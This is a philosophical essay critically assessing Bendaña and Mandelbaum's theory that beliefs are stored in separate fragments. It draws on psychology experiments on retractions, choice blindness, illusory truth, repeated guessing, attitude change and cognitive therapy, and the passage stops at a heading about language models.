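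Bendaña and Mandelbaum look for cases in which people use each of two contradictory beliefs in different circumstances. They do so because a defender of the Web could reply that conflicting evidence usually just leaves people unsure. Suppose one colleague tells Ana that the pharmacy closes at six, and an equally reliable one says eight. If she treats the two times as equally likely and leaves work early to be safe, her beliefs are consistent. The reply wouldn't work if she confidently relied on one time in the kitchen and on the other at the office.

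Even such cases would support only selective access, which the single-store account also allows. Inferring separate structures requires another premise, such as that people would soon notice a contradiction within a single store. But Norby's octopus example suggests that people may notice a contradiction only when they retrieve all the beliefs involved together, which may rarely happen.

The first step also requires evidence that both states are beliefs and that people had stored them before anyone asked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's minimal notion of belief is easy to satisfy, but an answer someone makes up on the spot may not express anything she had stored.

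### Does understanding a sentence mean believing it?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's most general reason for expecting contradictory beliefs is the Spinozan model of belief, which they take from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues. On this model, people automatically believe every claim they understand, and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. Since people encounter many conflicting claims and are often too busy or distracted to reject the false ones, they should acquire many contradictory beliefs. On the rival Cartesian model, people first consider a claim without believing it, and accepting and rejecting it both take effort.

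The main evidence comes from experiments on cognitive load, in which a second task takes up people's attention. Porot and Mandelbaum give the example of the sentence "corn is Angola's second-largest export", shown with a note that it is false. People who read such a sentence under load tend to remember it later as true. But load doesn't make them remember a sentence as false when it was labeled true. The Spinozan model explains this asymmetry well, because in that model only rejecting a claim takes effort, so load disrupts only rejection. If accepting a claim also took effort, we would expect load to cause mistakes in both directions.

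The asymmetry may have a different cause. People could store the sentence without believing it, add a mental note if it is false, and assume during the test that any sentence without a note is true. If load prevented them from adding the note, they would make the same mistakes even though they hadn't believed the sentence when they read it. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that people use these claims as premises in further inferences, rather than just repeating them. That is a good reason to call the resulting states beliefs, but the inferences also come after reading, so they don't show that people believed the sentence as soon as they understood it.

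Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the material. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov found that load made people misremember false statements as true only when learning that a statement was false gave them little information. In 2009 Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann found that people could reject false statements even under load if they had firm knowledge of the subject. If people believe claims automatically only when they know little about the subject, the Spinozan model implies many false beliefs but far fewer contradictions. Most people have no opinion about Angola's exports, for example, so believing a false sentence about them doesn't contradict anything else they believe.

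Bendaña and Mandelbaum also need the contradictory beliefs to be in different fragments. They say a retraction heard under cognitive load should go into a new fragment. But by their own storage rules, someone who reads a claim and its retraction in the same room while distracted should store both in one fragment, and the contradiction should then trigger a revision.

### The warehouse fire

The best-known experiments on retraction use a story about a fire in a warehouse. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation, with one message on each page. The groups read different things about a storage closet:

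| Group | Message 5 | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The closet was empty. | None |
| Immediate correction | The closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. | Message 6: the closet was empty. |
| Delayed correction | The closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. | Message 12: the closet was empty. |

The students wrote down what they remembered, did an unrelated task for ten minutes and then answered questions. Ten questions were about facts in the messages and ten required an inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. The last two asked whether the students had noticed any correction or contradiction. Both groups that had read a correction mentioned the paint and gas cylinders significantly more often than the control group, without adding that these items hadn't been there.

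Johnson and Seifert included the immediate correction to test an earlier explanation that people accept the correction but fail to find all the conclusions they have already drawn from the false report. If that were the whole explanation, an immediate correction should have worked better than a later one, because it left people very little time to draw conclusions. But the two corrected groups made about the same number of inferences from the false report. Johnson and Seifert reported the same result in two further experiments in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994).

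Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that in the 1994 experiments all the students in the delayed group and over 90 per cent of those in the immediate group recalled the correction. Even so, 90 per cent of those who saw the correction referred to the paint or gas, and on average 4.9 of their ten inferences fitted the false report. For instance, someone answered "burning paint" when asked about the toxic fumes. Other answers relied on the correction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people believed both the report and its correction, and that the kind of question determined which belief they used.

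Some answers may not express beliefs. The question "What was the possible cause of the toxic fumes?" invites speculation, and someone who knows that the closet was empty might still mention paint because she can't think of anything else. We should also compare these figures with answers from people who never read the false report.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, made this comparison in an online replication with French speakers. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four possible answers according to how plausible they found them. One answer to each question fitted the false report. The 23 people in the control group gave these answers an average of 15.8 points out of 60, close to the 15 that an even split would give. The 21 people who had read the report and its correction gave them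 an average of 21.7 points.

The false report therefore accounted for only about six of those 21.7 points. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.08 to 1.29), less than half the 1.52 found in the original experiment. The groups were so small that the true effect could be large or close to zero, although Laurent and colleagues say their estimate is close to what other research on retractions has found.

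They also describe a 2019 study by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group read that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. This group hadn't read the earlier report, but it referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had. Perhaps mentioning paint is enough to make people think of it, or perhaps the correction had worked and both groups were guessing. Neither explanation requires that people believed there was paint in the closet. The Spinozan model could explain the result by saying that the control group briefly believed the words it read, but then it would be very hard to find a control group that hadn't acquired the false belief.

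In another conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that people drew inferences from information that helped to explain the events, whether or not it had been discredited, but not from the same content mentioned only in passing. Laurent and colleagues note that corrections work better if they offer a different explanation, such as arson. This suggests that people return to the paint because their account of the fire has a gap without it.

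A single store can explain this pattern. Laurent and colleagues describe an account in which the false report and its correction compete in memory. A suitable cue brings back the report automatically, while retrieving the correction takes effort. A question about toxic fumes is a good cue for burning paint, and a question about corrections is a good one for the correction. Warnings might help by prompting people to make the effort. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that telling people about this particular effect beforehand reduced their reliance on the outdated information but did not eliminate it.

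Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest instead that people put the false report into a fragment about the causes of the fire and the correction into another, either because the correction didn't offer a different cause or because it came later. This is hardest to believe for the immediate correction, which people read on the next page, in the same room, and which explicitly denied that the closet had contained paint or gas. If turning a page is enough to open a new fragment, it is hard to see how any fragment could contain more than a few sentences. Otherwise, the report and the correction should have ended up in the same fragment.

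### A theory and the data against it

In another of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's cases, a 1992 study by Anderson and Kellam, people thought about how a firefighter's attitude to risk might be connected with firefighting, and came to believe in a particular connection. They then saw a graph of data that contradicted this belief, which they understood and accepted. They later used the belief from their own reasoning to answer questions about concrete cases, but used the belief from the data to answer general questions.

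People seem to have kept both beliefs and used each for a particular kind of question, which is the sort of pattern the Web has trouble explaining. But to find out how much the earlier reasoning contributed, we would also need answers from people who saw only the data, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't report any. Those people might have answered the concrete questions the same way because anybody would think of the theory when imagining a particular firefighter.

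The two beliefs also may not contradict each other. Suppose someone has reasoned that cautious people make better firefighters, and then sees data in which the cautious ones did worse. She could believe that caution usually helps and that these firefighters were an exception. When asked about a new firefighter, she may rely on her theory because she doesn't think the data apply to him. Her beliefs would contradict each other only if she took the data to be about firefighters in general.

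Even if they do contradict each other, we may not need fragments to explain her answers. A description of a particular person could cue a story about why caution helps, while a question about the general trend could cue the graph. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would have to say that the two kinds of question open different fragments, but it isn't clear which headings would match concrete questions and not general ones. Norby could object that knowing the kind of question is already enough to predict everything the fragments are supposed to predict.

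### Arguing for the opposite opinion

In research on choice blindness, experimenters secretly switch what people have chosen. In the first well-known experiment, described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people chose the more attractive of two faces. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the picture of the other face and asked why they had chosen it. People failed to notice 87 per cent of the switches at the time. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

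Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues in the Swedish news. One statement was that the government should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail on a large scale. When people turned back to the first page, a slip carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have agreed with permitting it.

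The experimenters asked people to read three of their answers aloud and explain them, but two of the three statements had been reversed. People noticed about 47 per cent of the reversals, either correcting them or saying afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

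Hall and colleagues could compare what people said about reversed and unchanged statements, though they had no separate control group. Three raters, who didn't know the original answers, judged which side each explanation supported. People mostly argued for their original opinion when the statement was unchanged, and for the opposite when they had accepted a reversal. All three raters agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued against their original opinion at least once.

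Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of all Swedes have no real opinions on much-debated moral questions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think Fragmentation can avoid this conclusion. On their view, these people hold contradictory opinions, and different stimuli bring out each one.

But the experiment doesn't show that people held the second opinion before they read the altered page. The page showed their own mark next to the reversed statement, and the experimenter then summed up their position on it with a question that began, for example, "so you do agree that". Together these are fairly good evidence of what a person has just said. Someone who trusts that evidence may look for reasons to hold the opinion and find some. Hall and colleagues leave open whether people had stored their attitudes or created them in response to the context.

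Someone can argue for either side of an issue without holding contradictory opinions or lacking opinions altogether. Ana may believe that surveillance helps the police to catch criminals and that it violates people's privacy. These beliefs are consistent, so a single store could contain both, and she can use the first to argue for surveillance and the second to argue against it. If she usually cares more about privacy, she will give much the same answer in most surveys, even if she has never stored an overall verdict on surveillance. The altered page gets her to argue from the belief about crime instead.

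Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that people acquired the second opinion automatically when they read the reversed statement, but people read both statements in the same park, only minutes apart, so the second opinion should have gone into the same fragment as the first. There is also some evidence that the switch changes what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that within seconds of an unnoticed switch, people can show a stronger preference for the option they had rejected. If the new preference replaces the old one, people don't have both. To show that they have both, experimenters would have to bring back the original preference without giving people a new reason for it, and then do the same with the other preference.

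### Repeating what people know is false

People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and usually explain it by fluency, which is how easily people process a sentence. *Knowledge Does Not Protect against Illusory Truth*, a 2015 paper by Fazio and colleagues, reported that the effect occurs even when people know that the statement is false. We would expect such knowledge to protect people, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum, who cite the paper, say that the Web predicts this too.

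People who read that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots found the statement more believable when they saw it again, even if they could correctly answer a question about what the skirt is called. According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, people who had to choose between "true" and "false" called about half of the known falsehoods true after a single repetition. People who ignored the statements and guessed would also call half of them true. To measure the effect of repetition, we need the rate for known falsehoods that people hadn't read before, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't give.

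Someone who can answer "kilt" clearly has the correct belief, but it is less clear that she has also stored the false one. If she relies on fluency, she may not judge the sentence true until she sees it again and finds it easy to read. Her memory must contain some trace of the first reading, but this could be a trace of just the words. Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention that people also find sentences truer when the font is easier to read, and nobody would say that those people had a stored belief in the statement before they saw it.

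The false belief might still be stored if people went on to use it in inferences. Suppose someone read about the sari and then concluded that a shop in Edinburgh was likely to sell saris to bridegrooms. She would be doing more than judging how a sentence sounded, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum would have a better reason to attribute contradictory beliefs to her.

This case counts against the Web, because people fail to use something they know when it is directly relevant. But the reason may be that a sentence containing the word "sari" is a worse cue for "kilt" than a question about what the skirt is called. The person may judge the sentence by how familiar it seems and never retrieve what she knows. This explanation doesn't require separate structures for the knowledge and the familiarity.

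### Asking yourself twice

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's argument from the "crowd within" doesn't require anyone to have contradictory beliefs. The average of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most individual guesses, because their errors partly cancel out. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found a similar effect when one person guesses twice. They asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. In both groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater after three weeks.

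To see why averaging helps, suppose that both guesses are unbiased, which means that their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let the errors have the same variance s², and let r be the correlation between them. The variance of the average is then

(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2.

If r is 1, the second guess repeats the error of the first and averaging gains nothing. If r is 0, averaging halves the variance. Averaging still reduces the variance when r is between 0 and 1, so the errors don't have to be independent.

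Vul and Pashler reported that an immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later gave about a third. We can use these figures to estimate r. If different people's errors are uncorrelated, asking someone else reduces the variance by s²/2. Asking yourself again reduces it by s²(1 − r)/2, which is 1 − r times as much. So r was about 0.9 for the immediate guesses and about 0.67 after three weeks.

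Porot and Mandelbaum compare asking one person at different times with asking different people. They allow that the information may vary less within a person than between people, and these estimates suggest that it varies a lot less. If the second guess usually came from a fragment with its own separate information, we would expect a lower correlation. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that people often open the same fragment twice, or that the fragments contain many of the same beliefs, but we can't tell which from the figures.

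They argue that the Web can't explain the effect. If a person's first guess is based on everything she knows, a second guess with no new information should only add noise, and averaging the two should make things worse. This is correct if the first guess contains no noise of its own. But suppose each guess combines an error that the person makes both times, with variance M, and some independent noise, with variance N₁ for the first guess and N₂ for the second. The three variances are:

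- first guess: M + N₁
- second guess: M + N₂
- average: M + (N₁ + N₂)/4

The average is better than the first guess whenever N₂ is less than three times N₁. For example, with M = 90, N₁ = 10 and N₂ = 20, the first guess has a variance of 100, the second 110 and the average 97.5. Vul and Pashler also found that second guesses were usually worse than first ones, which fits this explanation. A defender of the Web can therefore explain the benefit of averaging by saying that people use everything they know but add some random error each time they turn it into a number.

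Vul and Pashler proposed that people have a probability distribution over possible answers and that each guess is a sample from it. Ana might think about 30 per cent of airports are in the United States, while giving some probability to 20 or 45. If she reports 20 the first time and 45 the second, the average will be closer to the centre of her distribution than either guess. Both guesses can come from a single representation, which doesn't have to contain a contradiction.

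This explanation can also account for why waiting helps. People who have just said 20 remember it, and may stay close to it or deliberately move away from it. After three weeks most will have forgotten their answer, so the second sample will depend less on the first. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also think that the first guess influences an immediate second guess. They add that a later guess is more likely to come from an unrelated fragment, but we don't need this claim to explain the benefit of waiting.

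Sampling and fragments aren't always alternatives. Bendaña and Mandelbaum count a sampling model of memory by Ecker and colleagues as a version of Fragmentation, because it includes duplicates, contradictions and updating that isn't global. The relevant difference is whether people sample numbers from one distribution or draw on different stored information each time. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by having some people make their second guess in the original room and others in a new one, after the same delay. If each room activates its own fragment, the errors in the two guesses should be less correlated when the room changes. If people sample from one distribution that doesn't depend on the room, the change should make no difference.

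### Which cases best support separate structures

The warehouse fire experiment provides the best support for separate structures. People remembered the correction but still used the false report, mainly to answer questions about causes. Laurent and colleagues replicated the effect, though it was smaller. Anderson and Kellam's experiment provides the next-best support. People again seem to have used each belief for its own kind of question, but it is less certain that the two beliefs conflict. In both experiments, a single store with different cues explains the answers at least as well as separate structures do.

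The crowd within is the third-strongest evidence. It suggests that people don't give the same estimate every time, but random error or sampling from one distribution would be enough to explain why averaging their guesses improves accuracy. Illusory truth is weaker evidence, since people may never store the false belief. Choice blindness is the weakest, because the opposite opinion may not exist until the experimenter shows people the altered page.

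All five cases are weaker evidence for separate structures than renewal, in which a change of room is enough to bring back an old response. As Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe them, none of these experiments varied the place or tested whether unrelated things learned together also came back together.

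## How fragments are revised, merged and kept apart

According to Locality, people normally update one fragment at a time, so news that Ana hears at the office leaves her kitchen fragment unchanged. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also hold that the mind automatically detects contradictions within a fragment but not between fragments.

One reason to expect something like this is that it would reduce how much checking a mind has to do. Someone with 1,000 beliefs has 499,500 pairs that could contradict each other. If her beliefs are divided into 20 fragments of 50, and she compares only beliefs in the same fragment, she has 24,500 pairs to check. Some contradictions involve three or more beliefs, like the one David Lewis found in his beliefs about a street and a railway line in Princeton. Fifty beliefs have more than 10¹⁵ subsets, so nobody could check even one fragment for every contradiction.

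*Belief revision in psychotherapy* (Grodniewicz, 2024) quotes a similar argument by Sommer and colleagues that keeping any fairly large set of beliefs consistent is an intractable problem. On their view, people's beliefs are consistent only occasionally, and even then it is because a few beliefs are active together, so fragmentation isn't the cause of inconsistency. This is a good argument that people check only some of their beliefs, but they would save as much work with a single store if they checked only the beliefs they had just retrieved.

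### One contradiction in four situations

Let P be Ana's belief that the pharmacy closes at six, and not-P her belief that it doesn't.

| Where the beliefs are | What happens | Which belief guides Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Both in one active fragment | The contradiction causes discomfort, and a repair begins | Whichever survives the repair |
| In different fragments, with only P's active | Nothing | P |
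| In different fragments, both active | The fragments merge and the weaker belief is lost or moved | The stronger one |
| Not-P in the active fragment, P sequestered in another | Nothing, unless something reactivates P | Not-P |

For the first situation, Bendaña and Mandelbaum rely on dissonance theory. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) describes the usual version of that theory. When people act against their own attitudes, the discrepancy makes them increasingly uncomfortable until they notice the discomfort and attribute it to what they did. They then reason their way to an attitude that fits their behaviour.

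People can also relieve the discomfort without changing their minds, by thinking about something else they value, concentrating on the feeling until it is less acute, or getting drunk. Bendaña and Mandelbaum regard these as temporary remedies, because the contradiction remains and the discomfort will return. If someone keeps her attention elsewhere for long enough, the fragment may become inactive, and the relief could then last for days or weeks. A more direct repair is to erase one of the beliefs or sequester it by moving it to a different fragment.

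Some repairs probably start without discomfort. Most people would not be distressed to find that they had two conflicting beliefs about a pharmacy's closing time, but they would still want to know which was right. Lewis said that he corrected his beliefs about Princeton as soon as he noticed that they conflicted. If trivial contradictions cause no discomfort, Bendaña and Mandelbaum need another process to explain how people repair them.

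In the second situation, Ana feels no discomfort and has no motive to change anything. The third situation might arise if her brother, at the kitchen table, asks what her colleague at the office said about the pharmacy. His question reminds her of the office and activates her office fragment while the kitchen fragment is still active. The mind then deletes, deactivates or sequesters the information that causes the contradiction and combines everything else into one new, consistent fragment, a process Bendaña and Mandelbaum call Merge.

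P and not-P are therefore handled in much the same way whether they were in one fragment or two, provided they are active together. The single-store account implies something similar, since people can notice a contradiction when they retrieve both beliefs at once. But merge should also affect the other beliefs in the two fragments. Once Ana has settled the closing time, she should find it easier to recall the printer code from her office fragment when she is in the kitchen. The single-store account implies no such change.

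An experimenter could test this by teaching people unrelated facts in two rooms, along with two contradictory claims, one in each room. Some people would then resolve the contradiction, while others would only think about both rooms for the same length of time. If Merge is right, being in one room should then help the first group recall the unrelated facts from the other room more than it helps the second group.

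In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention that two fragments could also synchronise without merging. The fragments would keep their contents and could diverge again later. It is hard to see how contradictory fragments could synchronise without either of them changing. Perhaps the idea is that they come to agree on the disputed belief and otherwise remain separate. Both of Ana's fragments would then have the new closing time, and only her office fragment would still have the printer code.

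### What happens to the rejected belief

Merge allows the mind to delete a belief, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum say in another footnote that they doubt people ever erase beliefs for cognitive reasons, such as no longer having evidence for them. A blow to the head could still erase one. Their doubt doesn't quite contradict Merge, which also allows the mind to deactivate or sequester the weaker belief. But if they are right, deletion should hardly ever happen, and the theory has to rely on the other two options.

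In this theory, whole fragments become active or inactive, so deactivating a single belief is an odd idea. If the mind can switch off P while the rest of P's fragment stays active, then beliefs are available one at a time, which is how Norby thinks memory works.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that sequestering a belief cuts its inferential connections and makes it less likely to become active again, but they don't say which fragment the belief goes to. If P went into the fragment for Ana's choir, she should start to believe again at choir practice that the pharmacy closes at six, which nobody would expect. If it went into a new fragment whose heading matched nothing she was ever likely to meet, she would have practically no way of retrieving it, and sequestering would differ very little from erasing.

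If people never erase beliefs, changing one's mind only rearranges them. People would still have most of the beliefs they had ever given up, and a suitable reminder could bring any of them back. This fits the return of extinguished responses, but it makes Multiple Resistance harder to understand. If Ana sequesters a copy of a belief each time she revises it, she still has the same number of copies, so that number can't explain why the belief gets weaker. The belief's strength would have to depend on how many copies are still where she is likely to use them.

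Ana also needs a way to decide which belief is weaker. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people give up the belief for which they have less evidence or, more likely, the one they identify with less. Ana presumably doesn't identify with either closing time. She should prefer the newer belief, but she can do this only if she remembers which one is newer or where each came from. If her fragments don't store this information, she may merge them and keep the wrong time.

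### Would merging lead back to a single store?

Even if fragments merge whenever a contradiction between them comes to light, several things could keep Ana from ending up with a single fragment, which would be much like the Web. The sleeping-dogs rule makes it less likely that two contradictory fragments will be active together. As Bendaña and Mandelbaum state it, Merge applies only to fragments with inconsistent information, so two active fragments that agree can stay separate. New environments also keep opening new fragments. And if the mind sequesters a rejected belief in a new fragment, merging two fragments leaves Ana with as many as before.

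We can see how new fragments might balance mergers with a simple calculation. Suppose Ana has N fragments and opens a new ones each week, and each pair of fragments has a small probability m of merging in a given week. Ignoring sequestered beliefs, the number of fragments stays about the same when

a = m × N(N − 1)/2.

If she opens two fragments a week and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of merging, N is about 200. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, N is about 64. More frequent merging leaves fewer fragments, but not necessarily just one.

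However, the fragments might become very unequal in size. Under the Size Principle, Ana opens her largest fragment when she can't find what she needs in any other way. The largest fragment would therefore be active unusually often, and it would contain more beliefs that could contradict those in another fragment. Each merger would make it larger still. Ana could end up with a mixture of the Web and Fragmentation, in which one fragment contains most of what she believes and many small ones cover places she has hardly visited.

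Beliefs about oneself would make the problem worse if they were all in one fragment that was active everywhere. Whenever Ana did something unreliable, the fragment for that setting would contradict her belief that she is reliable, and it would merge with the fragment about herself. Before long, most of her fragments would have merged into that one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum avoid this by saying that each fragment has its own copy of the belief. They could also avoid it by choosing synchronisation over Merge.

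### Forgetting what one used to think

Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence for Merge comes from studies of attitude change, including a 1970 study by Daryl Bem and H. Keith McConnell. People who have changed their minds often have trouble recalling their earlier attitude, even if they stated it recently, and when they have to guess, they tend to say it was the same as their present one. If Merge is right, the old and new attitudes were active together, and the mind then deleted the old one or put it where the person can't easily find it.

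Bendaña and Mandelbaum call Merge speculative and this evidence only "suggestive", but don't say what is missing. Even if people lose their old attitude, that is no evidence that it was in a separate fragment, or that the rest of that fragment joined another. The order of the questions may also have encouraged people to make their answers match.

Bem and McConnell explained the result differently, using self-perception theory, which holds that people often work out their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would. Wood (1982) reports in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* that supporters of the theory took people's mistakes about their earlier attitudes as a sign that attitudes are temporary judgments based on the cues present at the time. Someone who works out her attitude afresh may assume she has always had it, even though she hasn't merged or sequestered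 anything.

Greenwald (1975) explains that dissonance theory predicts more attitude change when people think about their old attitude first, because they are more aware of the conflict. Self-perception theory predicts less, because people who are aware of their attitude don't have to infer it from their behaviour. Merge seems to imply the same result as dissonance theory, since it happens only if the old attitude is active.

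Later studies of choice blindness give mixed evidence about whether the old attitude disappears. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports an experiment in which people rated how sympathetic they found others, and the experimenters altered some of the ratings. People later recalled their original rating exactly in 46.2 per cent of the altered cases and 45.8 per cent of the unaltered ones. They reported the altered rating as their own in only 2.7 per cent of cases. So the changes did not erase or hide the original rating.

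*Self-delivered misinformation* describes another experiment, in which the experimenters altered people's own earlier statements. When people didn't notice, 68 per cent of their answers in a later memory questionnaire had changed in the direction of the alteration. Only 19 per cent of their answers about unaltered statements had changed. The two studies measured different things, because someone can give a new answer and still recall her original one when asked.

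The new attitude can also last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to political questions. People corrected only half of the alterations, and their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given arguments for the altered answers. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* reports that people who wrote an essay against their own view moved towards the essay's position by 0.55 standard deviations. A week later, they were still 0.50 standard deviations from where they had started.

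These results fit Merge if the old attitude is now hard to find. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum also say that implicit biases come back within days because an intervention changes only one fragment. They can attribute a lasting change to fragments merging and a temporary one to fragments staying separate. Without a separate way to find out which fragments were active together, the theory doesn't predict which changes will last.

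They also mention Hall and colleagues' survey with the reversed statements as related evidence for Merge, although they use the same survey to argue that people hold both opinions. If the two opinions had merged, people would no longer have both readily available. People could keep both only if the opinions were never active together, or if the mind sequestered one.

### Contradictions that people notice and keep

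The warehouse-fire study is a problem for Merge if the false report and its correction were ever active together. They probably were when people read the correction. To understand that the closet was empty, contrary to the earlier message, a reader has to remember that message, and one group had read it only a page before. The two may not have been active together while people answered the questions about causes, since Johnson and Seifert asked about corrections last.

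If the fragments merged at that point, people should have deleted or sequestered the false report. But sequestering is supposed to cut a belief's inferential connections, and people used the false report mainly in inferences. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that nobody connected the two messages while reading, but then it is odd that nearly everyone could recall the correction afterwards. In a stricter test, people would state both messages and say which was right before answering any questions about causes. If they still blamed the fumes on burning paint, this would be strong evidence against Merge.

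Aronowitz gives a much older example, from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine had come to believe that God is immaterial, but he couldn't stop picturing God as something spread out through space. He tried to drive these images from his mind, but they came back immediately. He knew that the two ways of thinking conflicted and was upset about it, which ought to lead to a repair.

Aronowitz suggests that the division may have persisted because one way of thinking was visual and the other abstract. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could build a reply on this, since the automatic detection they propose applies to explicit contradictions, and a picture of something that fills space isn't the negation of a sentence. They could also reply that Augustine only imagined a material God and no longer believed in one, but their minimal notion of belief makes this harder to claim, especially if he drew conclusions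 from the picture.

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti objects more generally that compartments can't explain why people keep contradictions they know about. Her main example is the "Asian disease problem", from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People choose between two responses to an outbreak, and many change their preference when the experimenters describe the same outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved. Some still wouldn't change their answers after the experimenters explained that the outcomes were the same.

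Lengbeyer (2025), in *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, replies that people who seem to have both commitments at once may be switching rapidly between them without noticing as their immediate purposes change, for example between choosing how to respond to the disease and comparing two descriptions of it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow for switching this fast, citing research in which people changed between trusting and distrusting frames of mind from one trial to the next, with exposures of 800 milliseconds.

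This reply could explain away almost any counterexample to Merge, because it treats two fragments as active together if people resolve the contradiction and as alternating if they don't. The reply also makes it hard to see how people ever compare two conflicting beliefs, which they must do to reject one. Lengbeyer's reply would be much more convincing with a measure of switching that didn't depend on whether people resolved the contradiction.

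### Changing a belief in therapy

Cognitive behavioural therapy is partly based on the idea that harmful beliefs cause or prolong mental suffering. In cognitive restructuring, a therapist helps a client examine the evidence against such a belief so that the client will revise it. Grodniewicz argues that this assumes something like the Web. If beliefs are fragmented and revision is local, we should expect the change to stay in the fragments that were active during therapy.

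His example is John, a fictional man based on elements of several real cases, whose parents were violent alcoholics. John believes he always has to be on guard or other people will hurt him. In therapy he considers how trustworthy and loving his partner Jill has been, and says sincerely that he needn't be on guard with her. But during small quarrels he overreacts and thinks he should never have opened up to her.

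Grodniewicz thinks John has changed his mind, but only in the fragments he uses in therapy and in calm reflection, and that many other fragments still contain copies of the old belief because he learned it in many situations. A defender of the Web could say instead that John hasn't really changed his mind yet. Grodniewicz adds that his own explanation lets the therapist treat John's experience as genuine, rather than telling him that he doesn't believe what he says. That may be a good reason for a therapist to prefer it, but it isn't evidence that John has more than one copy of a belief.

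Therapists often ask clients to continue this work at home, and clients who do more homework tend to improve more. Grodniewicz says we would expect this if homework revises the belief in more fragments. But more motivated clients probably do more homework, and extra practice could help even if all their beliefs were in a single store.

He also points out that a context can include a person's emotional state as well as a place. John can examine his beliefs at home or on the train, but hardly in the middle of an argument, when he is too upset to reason carefully. If he stops to calm down, he leaves the context that made the old belief active. On this view, he can't revise the fragments that most need revising while they are active.

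Since a reminder can activate a second fragment, describing last night's quarrel to his therapist should activate John's fragment for the quarrel alongside the one he uses in therapy. Under Merge, the two should then combine, and the new belief should replace the old one. Clients often tell their therapists about such quarrels, so if Merge worked this easily, restructuring should be very effective. Grodniewicz replies in part that thinking about an issue doesn't activate most of the fragments that contain beliefs about it. That would explain why John overreacts in some other situation, but not why he does so the next time he has the same quarrel. Perhaps calmly describing a quarrel isn't enough to activate its fragment. Grodniewicz suggests that techniques such as acting out a scene might activate more fragments during a session.

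Some therapists think instead that restructuring leaves the harmful belief unchanged and makes a more helpful one easier to retrieve. On this model, John would retrieve his old belief during quarrels because anger is such a good cue for it, and all his beliefs could be in a single store. Grodniewicz finds this model more compatible with fragmentation than the usual one, but wonders how therapy could ensure that the helpful belief becomes active rather than the harmful one.

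Grodniewicz's argument is theoretical, and he says he isn't testing whether the therapy works. Researchers disagree about whether clients get better because their beliefs change, and many relevant studies haven't ruled out that clients' beliefs change because they feel better. Even if restructuring had little effect outside the clinic, we would still need to find out whether the old belief had survived in a separate copy.

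### Premises that never meet

Logicians say that a person's beliefs are closed under conjunction if, whenever she believes P and believes Q, she also believes the single claim "P and Q". They are closed under known entailment if she believes everything that she knows to follow from something she believes. Writing B for "she believes" and K for "she knows", the two principles are:

- if B(P) and B(Q), then B(P and Q)
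- if B(P) and K(P entails Q), then B(Q)

Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that on almost any fragmented view, belief satisfies neither principle. For instance, Ana may learn at home that her mother's tablets will run out on Thursday, and at the office that the pharmacy will be closed that day, but never connect the two facts and think of going on Wednesday.

The failure of closure also keeps Ana from having to believe everything. If her beliefs were closed under conjunction, believing P in one fragment and not-P in another would mean believing "P and not-P". In standard logic, every claim follows from a contradiction, so if she knew this and her beliefs were also closed under known entailment, she would have to believe every claim.

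People can have good reasons to reject a conjunction even when their beliefs aren't fragmented. Suppose Ana writes a guide to her town with 100 independent claims, and is 99 per cent sure of each. The probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so she can reasonably believe each claim without believing that the whole guide is correct. Rereading the guide wouldn't change this. In the tablets case, though, reminding her of both facts at once should be enough for her to accept their conjunction.

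## Storage and access inside a trained language model

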